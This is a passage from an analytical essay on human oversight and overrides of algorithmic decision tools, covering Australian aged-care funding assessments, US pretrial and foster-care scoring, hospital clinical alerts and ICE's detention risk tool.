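The total is small compared with the more than 200,000 assessments the department completed in 2024–25. There was roughly one review for every 370 assessments, though the two figures cover different periods. But reviewers changed or set aside 132 of the 224 original decisions they ruled on, or 59 percent.

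Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate. People request a review when they think something is wrong, so their cases should contain more errors than average. The withdrawn requests are also hard to interpret, because some people may have given up and others may have withdrawn after the department corrected the mistake. The share of the 541 challenged decisions that needed changing could be anywhere from 24 percent, if none of the withdrawn and rejected requests had merit, to 83 percent, if all of them did. The 132 successful reviews may also have exposed wrong inputs more often than faults in the formula.

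Reviews and complaints are a poor substitute for an override log because they depend on the older person to act. An assessor could record a disagreement in a minute, but a person with dementia or no family nearby may never complain. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's submission, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), similarly argues that a system based on complaints puts an undue burden on older people, especially the most vulnerable, and can't by itself secure their rights.

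Complaints also reveal only the errors that leave people with too little, because hardly anyone complains about receiving too much. Suppose the algorithm places 500 of 10,000 people too low and 500 too high. If one in ten of those placed too low asks for a review, the department receives 50 requests, a review rate of 0.5 percent, although 10 percent of the levels are wrong. The department learns nothing about the 500 people placed too high, whose excess funding could have paid for some of the missing care.

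### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on 26 October.

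Anderson found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He agreed with the department that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's decisions. One of his ten recommendations was that Parliament change the law so delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

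He strongly criticised how the rule was made. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. In the October 2025 emails, officials were still debating the limits of the law less than two weeks before it took effect, which is consistent with his criticism.

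Anderson also found that the department had failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, which examined an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One was to provide plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

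Without more openness, he wrote, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The method itself may be simple enough for an expert to check, but the rules set out only the first two layers and omit the equations for the compounding factors, so an outsider could not recalculate Joan's level. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson could not yet tell whether experts could reproduce results from it.

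In its response to the Ombudsman, the department supported its claims about testing by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reports evidence to the Senate that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The 2023 trial provided data for developing the classification, which is different from testing whether the finished version gives people the right level.

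Even the 22,002 assessments provided little data on some needs. Taylor Fry found that assessors had used each of three questionnaires, two on incontinence and one on depression, in fewer than 3 percent of cases, or at most about 660 people. It thought this was probably because few people met the criteria. Assessors also seldom used the questionnaires on memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

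Anderson also criticised the oversight of assessors. UA.News reports that the department had not checked that all of them held the required clinical qualifications, and Social Mag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. Missing qualifications would weaken the case for letting assessors override the algorithm, but they would also weaken the department's case, because the same assessors supply every answer the algorithm uses.

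The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. It therefore does not support Orange City Life's summary that many of the results "were inappropriate". The report is good evidence that the department could not show the system was fair, but does not establish that the algorithm usually gives people too little.

In a fairly simple test of the results, two experienced assessors could each choose a level for the same few hundred randomly selected people without seeing the algorithm's result. If the assessors usually agreed and the algorithm assigned lower levels, that would suggest a fault in the algorithm. If the assessors often disagreed, the case for a standard formula would be stronger. Researchers would also need to follow people's later health, since two assessors can make the same mistake.

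### The Senate committee and the government's response

The department "noted" but did not accept the recommendation to restore an override, and pointed to its narrower escalation process. Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right". They promised to consider the report and announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms. The government is due to publish that review in the first half of 2027.

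In November 2026, a Senate committee went further in an interim report on Support at Home. It made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, HeadTopics reports. Senators argued, based on complaints and testimony, that the algorithms often underestimate people's needs. They may be right, but this evidence can't establish an error rate.

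The Greens and the opposition Coalition support the recommendation. Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne chairs the inquiry. Labor's senators reserved their view until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that officials are already reviewing the priority mechanism.

The opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill to restore the override. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The committee's call for immediate legislation suggests the bill had not become law by November. Assessors must therefore still accept the algorithm's level for ongoing home support. The government's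 plan for January 2027 would let the department reconsider that level, but only in exceptional circumstances.

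## Pretrial officers and foster-care caseworkers: changes made before the decision is taken

An Australian assessor who can't change a person's funding level could still change one of the answers that produce it. Published accounts don't establish whether assessors do this, but some American pretrial officers and foster-care caseworkers have told researchers about doing something similar. The officers prepare the risk score that a judge sees at a bail hearing, and the caseworkers fill in the assessment that helps set a foster parent's pay.

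For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services: first 26 supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, then 48 people in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same tool. The Virginia group was mostly officers and their supervisors but included 16 public defenders. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and went into two jails.

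### Before the hearing

A pretrial officer in Virginia usually interviews the defendant in jail and assigns points for facts such as employment and history of drug abuse. The total gives a risk level, and a fixed chart combines that level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. The officer then puts the recommendation in a report for the judge and the lawyers.

Officers have a lot of discretion in scoring the interview. One told Riley that a defendant counted as employed if he worked 20 hours a week, whether or not he paid tax on the income. A colleague in the same agency said the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs didn't count. If a man did 25 hours of casual building work a week, the first officer would score him as employed and the second as unemployed, though neither would be trying to change the outcome.

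When a defendant was close to the line between a recommendation for release and one against it, another officer sometimes went back and changed the answers on employment and drug abuse to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answer to help the defendant. Because the definitions are loose, both answers may have been defensible, so it would be hard to call this falsification. But the officer was choosing between them by looking at the result, which a standard score is supposed to prevent.

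Some defendants reach court without a score. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff falsely recorded defendants as refusing interviews to avoid arranging them. A public defender told Riley that a note saying a defendant had not cooperated counts against the defendant in court.

### Riley's four attributes

To disagree officially with the algorithm, a pretrial officer enters a different staff recommendation and justifies it in a short paragraph. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15 percent of recommendations. Officers can also describe aggravating or mitigating facts to the court without entering an override, which lets them avoid the limit.

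Suppose an officer handles 200 cases and disagrees with the tool in 50 of them. The limit allows her 30 overrides. If she deals with the other 20 through notes or borderline answers, her override rate will be 15 percent, although she disagreed with 25 percent of the recommendations. The state could take this as evidence that the limit works.

Riley uses "override" more broadly than usual to cover all of these practices, including changes to the inputs. Her taxonomy describes each practice by four attributes: how far rules or conventions govern it (formality), whether it leaves a record that identifies the officer (traceability), who can see it (observability) and whether it breaks an explicit rule (enforceability). The table applies these attributes to four practices from her interviews.

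| Practice | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a different recommendation, with a reason | State procedure | Both recommendations and the reason | Judge and lawyers | Breaks a rule only above the 15 percent limit | Write-over |
| Leave the recommendation but add aggravating or mitigating facts | Accepted practice | A note, but no override | Judge and lawyers | Breaks no rule | Write-around |
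| Change a borderline answer | Informal | The final answer, unless the system keeps earlier ones | Probably only the officer | Breaks a rule only if the answer contradicts the manual | Write-around |
| Attach a supervisor's narrative where no override procedure exists | Local custom | The narrative | Judge | No rule against it reported | Write-around |

In the last example, the head of pretrial services had built a good relationship with the judges, partly by bringing cake to their meetings. She then arranged for them to receive her supervisors' narratives with the other case papers.

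Central control removes some of this discretion. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that needs no interview. But its officers also write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, which Riley points out they can use to steer a judge away from the recommendation. The judge can at least read such a report and disagree with it, which she can't do with an altered answer she doesn't know about.

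### Why officers step in

Some officers have professional reasons for departing from the tool's result. One said she would not recommend release for a homeless defendant who used heroin every day and had no family or friends, because he might die. The tool estimates only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, not the risk of an overdose. If she enters an override, the judge can read her reason and decide whether it justifies jail. But if she gets the same result by changing an answer in the tool, the judge sees a defendant who seems more likely to miss court or be arrested again, and doesn't learn of her actual concern. Another officer with the same concern might recommend release with drug counselling.

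Other reasons were personal. Several officers feared blame if they recommended release for someone charged with rape, murder or child sexual abuse, even if the person had no record. One preferred to recommend against bond and leave the risk to the judge: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me".

Organisational pressures work in both directions. The state questioned one officer who overrode often, and he knew that it periodically reviewed his compliance rate. In another agency, prosecutors had made officers feel personally responsible for unpopular recommendations, so the agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the computer generated the recommendation and that it didn't reflect anyone's professional opinion. The disclaimer protects the officers, but it also gives the judge a reason to take the recommendation less seriously.

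### Judges who use the score for protection

Judges also worry about blame. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Sino Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University and the American Bar Foundation, interviewed 27 judges in four courts and observed one of the courts for 50 hours. Most hearings there began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges briefly gave their own view of the case "despite" the score. In one hearing, a public defender was citing his client's low score when the judge interrupted to order detention because the case involved a high-capacity ammunition magazine.

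Judges can use scores to defend lenient decisions as well as punitive ones. One judge said he sometimes cited the score to explain why he was not locking someone up when the victim wanted him to. This fits Albright's evidence from Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation seemed to make leniency safer for judges.

Another judge found the score most useful when he had rushed into court without time to read the file. At those times he would be least likely to notice that an officer had counted a working man as unemployed. Judges were more sceptical of scores in the county where they hardly knew the officers who prepared them.

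Together, the two studies suggest how fear of blame could build up from one stage to the next. An officer recommends detention so that the judge will be responsible for any release, and the judge can then release the defendant only by going against a professional's written advice. Neither study followed individual cases through both stages, so this is a guess.

### A required score that affects pay

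Foster-care caseworkers in Wisconsin have a stronger reason to alter inputs, because money depends on those inputs. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) describe a two-year ethnography, a study based on observing people at work, at a private non-profit agency that provides child-welfare services under a state contract. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and then interviewed 20 staff.

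Wisconsin law requires a standard assessment of children placed outside their homes, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Summary of proposed rule*, and the state chose the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths tool (CANS). Its designers intended the 104-item tool to help people share information and plan a child's care. Wisconsin also uses the answers to recommend mental-health services, choose among five levels of foster care and calculate payments. Caseworkers complete the assessment with information from the foster parents within 30 days of a child's arrival or move, and then every six months.

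Under a state rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature, part of the supplemental payment is a dollar amount multiplied by the child's points. If the rate were, hypothetically, $20 a point, this part would be $300 a month for a child with 15 points, and five more points would add $100.

Foster parents can therefore lose money by doing their job well. If they take a child to therapy and his behaviour improves, his next score falls and so does their pay. One supervisor complained that such parents could receive half as much as others who put in no effort.

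### What caseworkers changed

Staff told Saxena and Guha that they altered CANS scores in several kinds of cases. One child became severely depressed around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to leave work to care for the child full time. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff edited the scores in advance. In other cases, caseworkers exaggerated needs to stop a placement from breaking down, or because they thought the basic rate was too low. Some foster parents demanded whatever they had received for the last child, and a supervisor said this made case managers feel pressure to score children higher.

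Staff also changed scores to fit the places available. If CANS recommended a residential centre and none had room, they altered the answers until the recommendation matched a group home or foster home that had space, even if that home was poorly equipped for the child.

Caseworkers had official alternatives, at least on paper. Another rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature allows an exception when a child's needs exceed the level of a foster home, if there is enough support in place. Florence County's description of the state's payment policy lists an "exceptional rate" for needs so extreme that the normal payments can't sustain the placement. Saxena and Guha don't discuss either route. Caseworkers may have found them too slow or too narrow, since a foster parent who just thinks the basic rate is too low would not qualify for the exceptional one.

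The state's payment screen displays the CANS points, the child's level of need and the foster home's level of care, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (2021). If a caseworker altered the answers, these figures would still agree with one another.

| Practice | Design | What the official record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Raise scores before an expected crisis | Write-around | A child who already has severe symptoms |
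| Exaggerate needs to raise the pay | Write-around | A child with greater needs and a payment to match |
| Alter scores to fit an available home | Write-around | A child and a home that appear suited to each other |
| Obtain an exception for the home | Close to write-over | The original score, the home's lower level and the exception |
| Obtain the exceptional rate | Close to write-over | The original score and an additional payment |

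### Repair or unaccountable discretion

Saxena and Guha call the alterations "gamification" but think "repair work" describes them better, because caseworkers were putting in extra effort to make a badly designed system work for families. An agency director also rejected the charge of gaming, saying that government policy is always contradictory and that staff exist to interpret it.

The case of the child with seasonal depression supports her. The caseworkers knew something relevant that the form could not record, and the extra money would pay for care the child was going to need. The bargaining over pay is harder to defend. If payments depend on how hard a foster parent pushes, children with the same needs will bring in different amounts, and neither the public nor other foster parents can find out why. According to Saxena and Guha, new caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise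 payments without attracting attention, which suggests that staff did not think they were openly interpreting a policy.

Changing a child's answers can do harm even when the caseworker means well. The same answers determine services, so some children whose needs were exaggerated were sent to therapy they didn't need, at the expense of an underfunded system. The changes also hide the problem that caused them. Suppose the basic rate is too low for 300 foster families and caseworkers make up the difference by adding points. State officials will see 300 children with worsening mental health and may pay for more therapists, when the families needed a higher basic rate. Similarly, if a caseworker changes a child's answers to fit a free bed, that child's record is no longer evidence that the state needs more residential places.

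The unaltered scores were not a neutral baseline either. Saxena and Guha cite earlier research in which therapists, who were paid to treat the needs they found, detected more needs than caseworkers, who had to arrange extra appointments for each one.

Many caseworkers therefore seem to have altered scores as a form of repair, but that doesn't justify leaving the alterations off the record. Like Australia, Wisconsin could let staff keep the honest score and record their disagreement beside it. In Wisconsin, the disagreement would be a request for a different payment or placement. Some requests would fail, and some children would be worse off than under the secret system, but officials would see the disagreements.

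Another option is to separate the assessment from payments. The agency had its own tool, 7ei, which tracks seven aspects of a child's situation, including trauma and relationships, and isn't used to set payments. Staff discussed the scores together and mostly liked the tool. Saxena and Guha report no pressure to inflate its scores, though their claim that the tool improved outcomes is based on what staff told them.

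### How common the practices are

These interviews are good evidence that the practices exist and of how staff justify them, but not of how often they happen. Riley gives no count of officers who changed answers, and her detailed account of someone testing borderline answers comes from one person. Saxena and Guha report that 80 percent of their participants, 16 people at one agency, thought CANS had harmed social work practice, but they don't estimate what share of scores anyone altered. Only two of the 20 participants were case managers, the staff who deal directly with families, because the researchers sought out more experienced colleagues.

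The bias could go either way, because people may hide something that could get them fired or present an occasional favour as a regular stand against a bad system. Agency data specialists, who saw the records, told Saxena and Guha of several cases in which payments kept rising because of gaming. This offers some support, but payments can also rise because a child's needs grow.

Comparing scores with case notes would not be enough to establish tampering, because the two often disagree anyway. An auditor who treated every mismatch as tampering would accuse many honest people. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in 2,000 child-protection cases from Washington State. Among cases whose notes described an unsafe home, 31.5 percent had a "no risk" rating for that item on the state's risk assessment. The caseworker may have written the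 notes later, after the situation had changed, or may have recorded past harm in one place and present danger in the other.

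## Hospital alerts: override comments that exposed faulty rules

Hospital staff who disagree with an alert can usually dismiss it openly, whereas Wisconsin caseworkers hid their disagreement with an assessment tool by changing their answers. Some hospital staff type an irritated comment when they dismiss an alert. Researchers at Partners HealthCare, a Boston-area hospital group, read these comments and found faults in more than a quarter of the alert rules in use.

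### How an alert fires and what the log keeps

An alert is a message that appears when facts in a patient's electronic record meet the conditions of a rule. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a rule for amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid gland. If a patient has taken the drug for at least a year and has not had a thyroid test in the past year, the software recommends ordering one.

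Some alerts appear on the page, while "interruptive" ones hold up the clinician's work until she responds. She can accept the recommendation, often by clicking a button that places the order, or dismiss the alert and then choose a reason code or type a comment. The log can store the rule, the date, the patient, the user, her response and her reason, so this is a write-over design.

Hospital researchers usually count any dismissal as an override, even if the clinician doesn't disagree with the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports how clinicians responded to an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. They overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it fired, or 60 percent. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have followed the recommendation a week later,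 but the log would still show an override.

### What a high override rate leaves open

Reviews cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians override about 46 to 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. These rates are far higher than those in probation or bail, but they don't show that clinicians are making mistakes, because a careful doctor and a careless one can have the same override rate. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 alerts, of which 50 matter, and each overrides 950. The first reads every alert and acts on the 50 that matter. The second acts on 50 at random, so on average she misses 47 or 48 of those that matter.

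Staff at the Mayo Clinic often had good reasons to dismiss alerts. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,500 interruptive alerts there and found that 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent one asked staff to verify the drugs a new patient had been taking at home, and they took no action on it 99 percent of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share that task, and the alert fired if a physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished. Many physicians may have dismissed the alert because it wasn't their turn yet.

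An alert about common painkillers such as ibuprofen had a lower override rate, 37 percent. It fired for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians overrode it 60 percent of the time when the patient had been prescribed such a drug before. The paper's counts imply a rate of 4 percent for other patients. Clinicians probably reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again. That may be sensible, but some harms from painkillers appear only after long use, and the override rate doesn't measure how often the reasoning was right.

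### Judging overrides one at a time

Judging whether an override was right requires examining the case. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) set out to assess both the alert and the physician's response, using orders and patient records, in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*. Both assessments matter because physicians are right to dismiss a useless alert and may be wrong to accept it.

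*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in which a language model checked clinicians' documentation and raised a red alert for anything it classified as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought that 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions were not clinically justified.

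The published figures don't break down the unjustified decisions by how far the clinician followed the advice. But even if all 195 decisions that followed it fully were unjustified, 521 of the other 805 (65 percent) were too. Most of the full or partial departures therefore seem to have been mistakes in the panel's view.

Some decisions may look worse than they were because clinicians knew things about their patients that they hadn't written down. It is unclear how much the mistakes affected patients' care. The trial found no evidence that the system changed how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change. The result also provides little evidence about simpler rules, which may fire far more often on patients who don't need them.

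### Reading 4,868 comments

The Boston study began when a student reviewing overrides happened to notice that some comments were furious. Hospitals kept such comments for audit but seldom used them to look for faults. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested whether reading them systematically would reveal which rules were faulty.

The researchers collected the alerts that staff saw between May 2015 and March 2017. In that period, 282 rules fired at least once, and 120 of them had at least 10 comments. For each of the 120, the researchers drew 50 comments at random, or took all of them if there were fewer than 50. The sample contained 4,868 of 36,369 comments.

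Skye Aaron, the lead author, checked the comments against patients' records and the logic of the rules. Adam Wright, a co-author, then reviewed her findings on each rule, and the two discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

| Verdict | Test | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | The rule fired at least once when its stated conditions were not met | 62 |
| Could be improved | The rule worked as written, but at least once ignored an important fact in the record | 13 |
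| Not broken | Neither problem appeared in the sample | 45 |

The 75 faulty rules made up 62.5 percent of those examined and 27 percent of all 282. A single wrong alert was enough to count a rule as "broken", even if it misfired only once in 10,000 times, so these percentages don't measure the share of alerts that were wrong. The true number of faulty rules was probably higher than 75, because the researchers did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than 10 comments and could not find faults that nobody had complained about.

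### From complaint to repair

One of the broken rules concerned digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was meant to appear if potassium was below 3.0 or if nobody had measured it in the last 90 days. One clinician commented, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). Another complained that the alert had found no potassium result even though the patient had been tested.

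Aaron and colleagues traced the problem to results that weren't numbers. A laboratory may enter "hemolyzed" in place of a potassium level when damaged blood cells have spoiled the sample. Such a word in the record could trigger the alert even though the patient had no low result. The hospital's rule editors changed the alert to fire only for a numerical result below 3.0, and weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

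The comments helped locate the problem, but someone had to compare them with the records to find the cause. The fall in alerts may overstate the improvement. If the new rule fires only for a low test result, it no longer warns about patients without a recent test, and some of the 503 alerts that disappeared each week may have been useful.

Two other rules failed because of how they identified drugs. One recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker" and the rule didn't include that class. One clinician wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The other rule called for blood tests in patients taking cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. It didn't check how patients took the drug, so it also fired for those using cyclosporine eye drops, who don't need the tests.

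Hospitals seem to repeat these mistakes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) lists nine faults involving the way a patient takes a drug. Some caused false alerts, and others caused missed alerts. The carvedilol problem also reappeared. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that warned anaesthetists when a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker. One user commented that the patient had already received one. The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from the rule's list, and adding it cut alerts by 97 percent. Rules can have separate lists of the same drugs, so fixing one rule may leave the same fault in another.

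### Finding the useful comments

A hospital with little time could start with the rules most likely to be faulty. Aaron and colleagues tried three ways to rank the 120 rules, counting both "broken" and "could be improved" as faulty:

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 12 | 0.5 |
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with "cranky" words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
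| Share of comments flagged by a trained classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The first method probably failed because clinicians also use the comment box to record ordinary medical reasons, such as a planned discharge. The "cranky" method searched for words, phrases and punctuation that suggested annoyance. For the last method, Aaron labelled 10 comments per rule as worth investigating or not. The researchers then trained a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that classifies a new comment by how often its words and word pairs occurred in each group.

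The classifier took much more work and found only one more faulty rule in the top 20. Both methods beat a random order, but more than half of the rules were faulty, so 20 rules picked at random would have included about 12 faulty ones. The team built its list of cranky words from the same hospitals' comments, so the list might work less well elsewhere.

Partners decided not to use the classifier because the comments averaged only 25 characters and staff could read them all. Its alert team began receiving a daily email that listed every new comment and highlighted the cranky ones.

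Even a daily email can be too slow for a serious fault. At one of the two hospital systems that Rubins and colleagues studied, a team had temporarily set an alert about antidepressants and anaesthesia to fire for every adult, so that it was easier to screenshot. Someone then released that version to the whole system by mistake. Within minutes of clinics opening, users were complaining through a feedback link on the alert. The team fixed the fault within four hours, but by then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with the usual one or two a day.

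### Alerts that stop firing

Override comments are little help in finding alerts that fail to appear, because users can comment only on the alerts they see. The amiodarone rule identified the drug by an internal code, 40, which the hospital changed to 7099 in November 2009 without updating the rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the alert continued to fire for them but not for new patients. The number of alerts declined gradually as new patients replaced existing ones. One of the researchers discovered the fault by accident in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear.

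To estimate how many alerts the fault had suppressed, Wright and colleagues fitted a line to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends. The line predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but only 23,519 fired, leaving 9,774 missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can fire several times for one person.

The researchers then graphed all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had apparently edited the wrong rule, adding conditions about sex and smoking but leaving their values blank. The computer treated the blank conditions as false, so the alert could not fire. The researchers estimate that about 177,000 alerts failed to appear over 850 days.

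Graphs can also reveal sudden increases in alerts. After a server restarted, a drug-classification service stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, a group that includes aspirin. An alert then recommended antiplatelets for heart patients already taking them, and fired 94,343 times in 19 days instead of the expected 24,751. Users reported the fault almost immediately, but finding the cause took several weeks.

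Statistical software can search for such changes automatically. According to a summary in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, all six methods evaluated in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) found the known faults. Finding known faults is easier than finding new ones without many false alarms. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) used graphs and statistical limits to search five years of data on 226 rules. They identified 21 suspicious changes in 8,300 alert-months (one alert observed for one month), few enough for staff to investigate each one.

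A change in how often an alert fires may have nothing to do with the rule's code. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in the logic and no recent edit, but the clinic's practice had changed around that time, when it stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19.

| Problem | Override comments | Firing rate |
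|---|---|---|
| Steady false alerts, as with cyclosporine eye drops | Can reveal it | Looks normal |
| Sudden flood of false alerts, as with antiplatelet drugs | Can reveal it | Reveals it |
| Alert stops abruptly, as with lead tests | Cannot reveal it | Reveals it |
| Alert declines slowly, as with amiodarone | Cannot reveal it | Easy to miss |
| Hospital practice changes, as with masks | May explain the change | Shows the change but not its cause |

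### Language models as readers

Reading every comment becomes harder as the number grows. The rules in the first Boston study received about 55 comments a day. From January 2019 to June 2022, the same hospital group, by then called Mass General Brigham, received about 315 a day, based on the total that Rubins and colleagues report.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, tested whether a language model could help review override comments. They used 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. OpenAI's GPT-4 summarised the reasons for overriding each alert and listed sample comments under each reason. Two physicians independently wrote their own summaries. Five experts then rated all 24 summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

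GPT-4's summaries scored higher for completeness (3.4) than the physicians' (2.7). Scores for clarity and accuracy were about the same, and the experts found no invented content. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4's summaries were also significantly more useful, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the p-value of 0.011 was slightly above the researchers' threshold of 0.01.

These results suggest that even a 2024 model could save staff time, but the study didn't test whether the summaries helped anyone find a broken rule. If 499 clinicians write "patient declined" and one writes "already on carvedilol", a good summary of common reasons may leave out the carvedilol comment, even though it is the only one that points to a missing drug. A hospital could instead have a model compare each comment with the patient's record and report every apparent contradiction. It could test this approach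 on the Boston comments, many of which researchers have already checked.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue develops when clinicians see so many alerts that they begin to dismiss them out of habit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes it as a shift from deliberate to automatic thinking, with higher override rates. But another review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), warns against treating every override as a sign of fatigue, since the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of a valid exception.

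Faulty rules can cause harm later by contributing to alert fatigue. Suppose a doctor has rightly dismissed the digoxin alert ten times because of the "hemolyzed" fault. Her eleventh patient has a dangerously low potassium level of 2.6, but she dismisses the alert without reading it, out of a habit that the earlier overrides helped form.

Fatigue probably makes the log less informative too, because people who dismiss alerts out of habit have little reason to explain themselves. In two Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 38 percent of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43 percent, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. They typed a comment for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, and 68 percent of those comments were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh". Fatigue may not be the only cause, since the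 frequent use of "physician approved override" suggests that some staff were carrying out someone else's decision without knowing the reason for it.

A vague or hidden reason can also put a patient at risk. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that some reasons passed responsibility to another person, although other users often can't see these reasons. A doctor who writes "defer to primary team" may believe she has handed over the problem when nobody on that team will read her comment.

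When staff already override nearly every alert, the override rate hardly changes if a rule breaks. Suppose an alert fires 1,000 times a week and staff override it 950 times. A fault then adds 1,000 false alerts a week, and staff override all of them. The number of alerts doubles, but the override rate rises only from 95 to 97.5 percent. A manager who monitored only the override rate could easily miss the fault.

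The most direct remedy is to show fewer useless alerts. Liu and colleagues describe a Vanderbilt programme in which clinicians and alert specialists reviewed alerts together and cut unnecessary firings by 15 percent. A hospital like the Mayo Clinic could start with the few alerts that account for most overrides, although it may not be free to remove them. Mayo's experts said four of the eight most overridden long-running alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements.

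Requiring a typed reason for every dismissal would add to the workload and probably produce more meaningless entries like "Gjgfh". Rubins and colleagues' teams instead leave comments optional. They try to reply to everyone who sends written feedback through the link on an alert, explaining what they found and what they will do about it, which gives those staff a better reason to describe the next fault clearly.

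## US immigration detention: officers' overrides and changes to the risk tool

The Boston researchers checked hospital staff's complaints against patients' records before calling a rule faulty. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also changed a tool because staff kept overriding it, but the records it has released don't show that anyone first checked whether the staff were right.

ICE detains people whom the government wants to deport. The law requires detention for some of them, such as people with certain criminal convictions. ICE may detain the others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500 or release them without one, depending on whether they are likely to endanger the public or abscond. Since January 2013, ICE offices across the country have used the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend what to do.

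### How the tool reaches a recommendation

Law professor Kate Evans and political scientist Robert Koulish obtained the scoring rules after suing Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. Their 2020 paper, *Manipulating Risk*, explains how the tool works. An officer interviews the person, and the software adds criminal and immigration records from government databases. The officer notes any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the software checks whether the law requires detention.

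The software then calculates two scores. The public-safety score rises with the number, severity and recency of charges and convictions. The flight-risk score rises if the person has evaded removal before and falls if they have a stable address, close family or other local ties. The software then converts each score into a low, medium or high rating.

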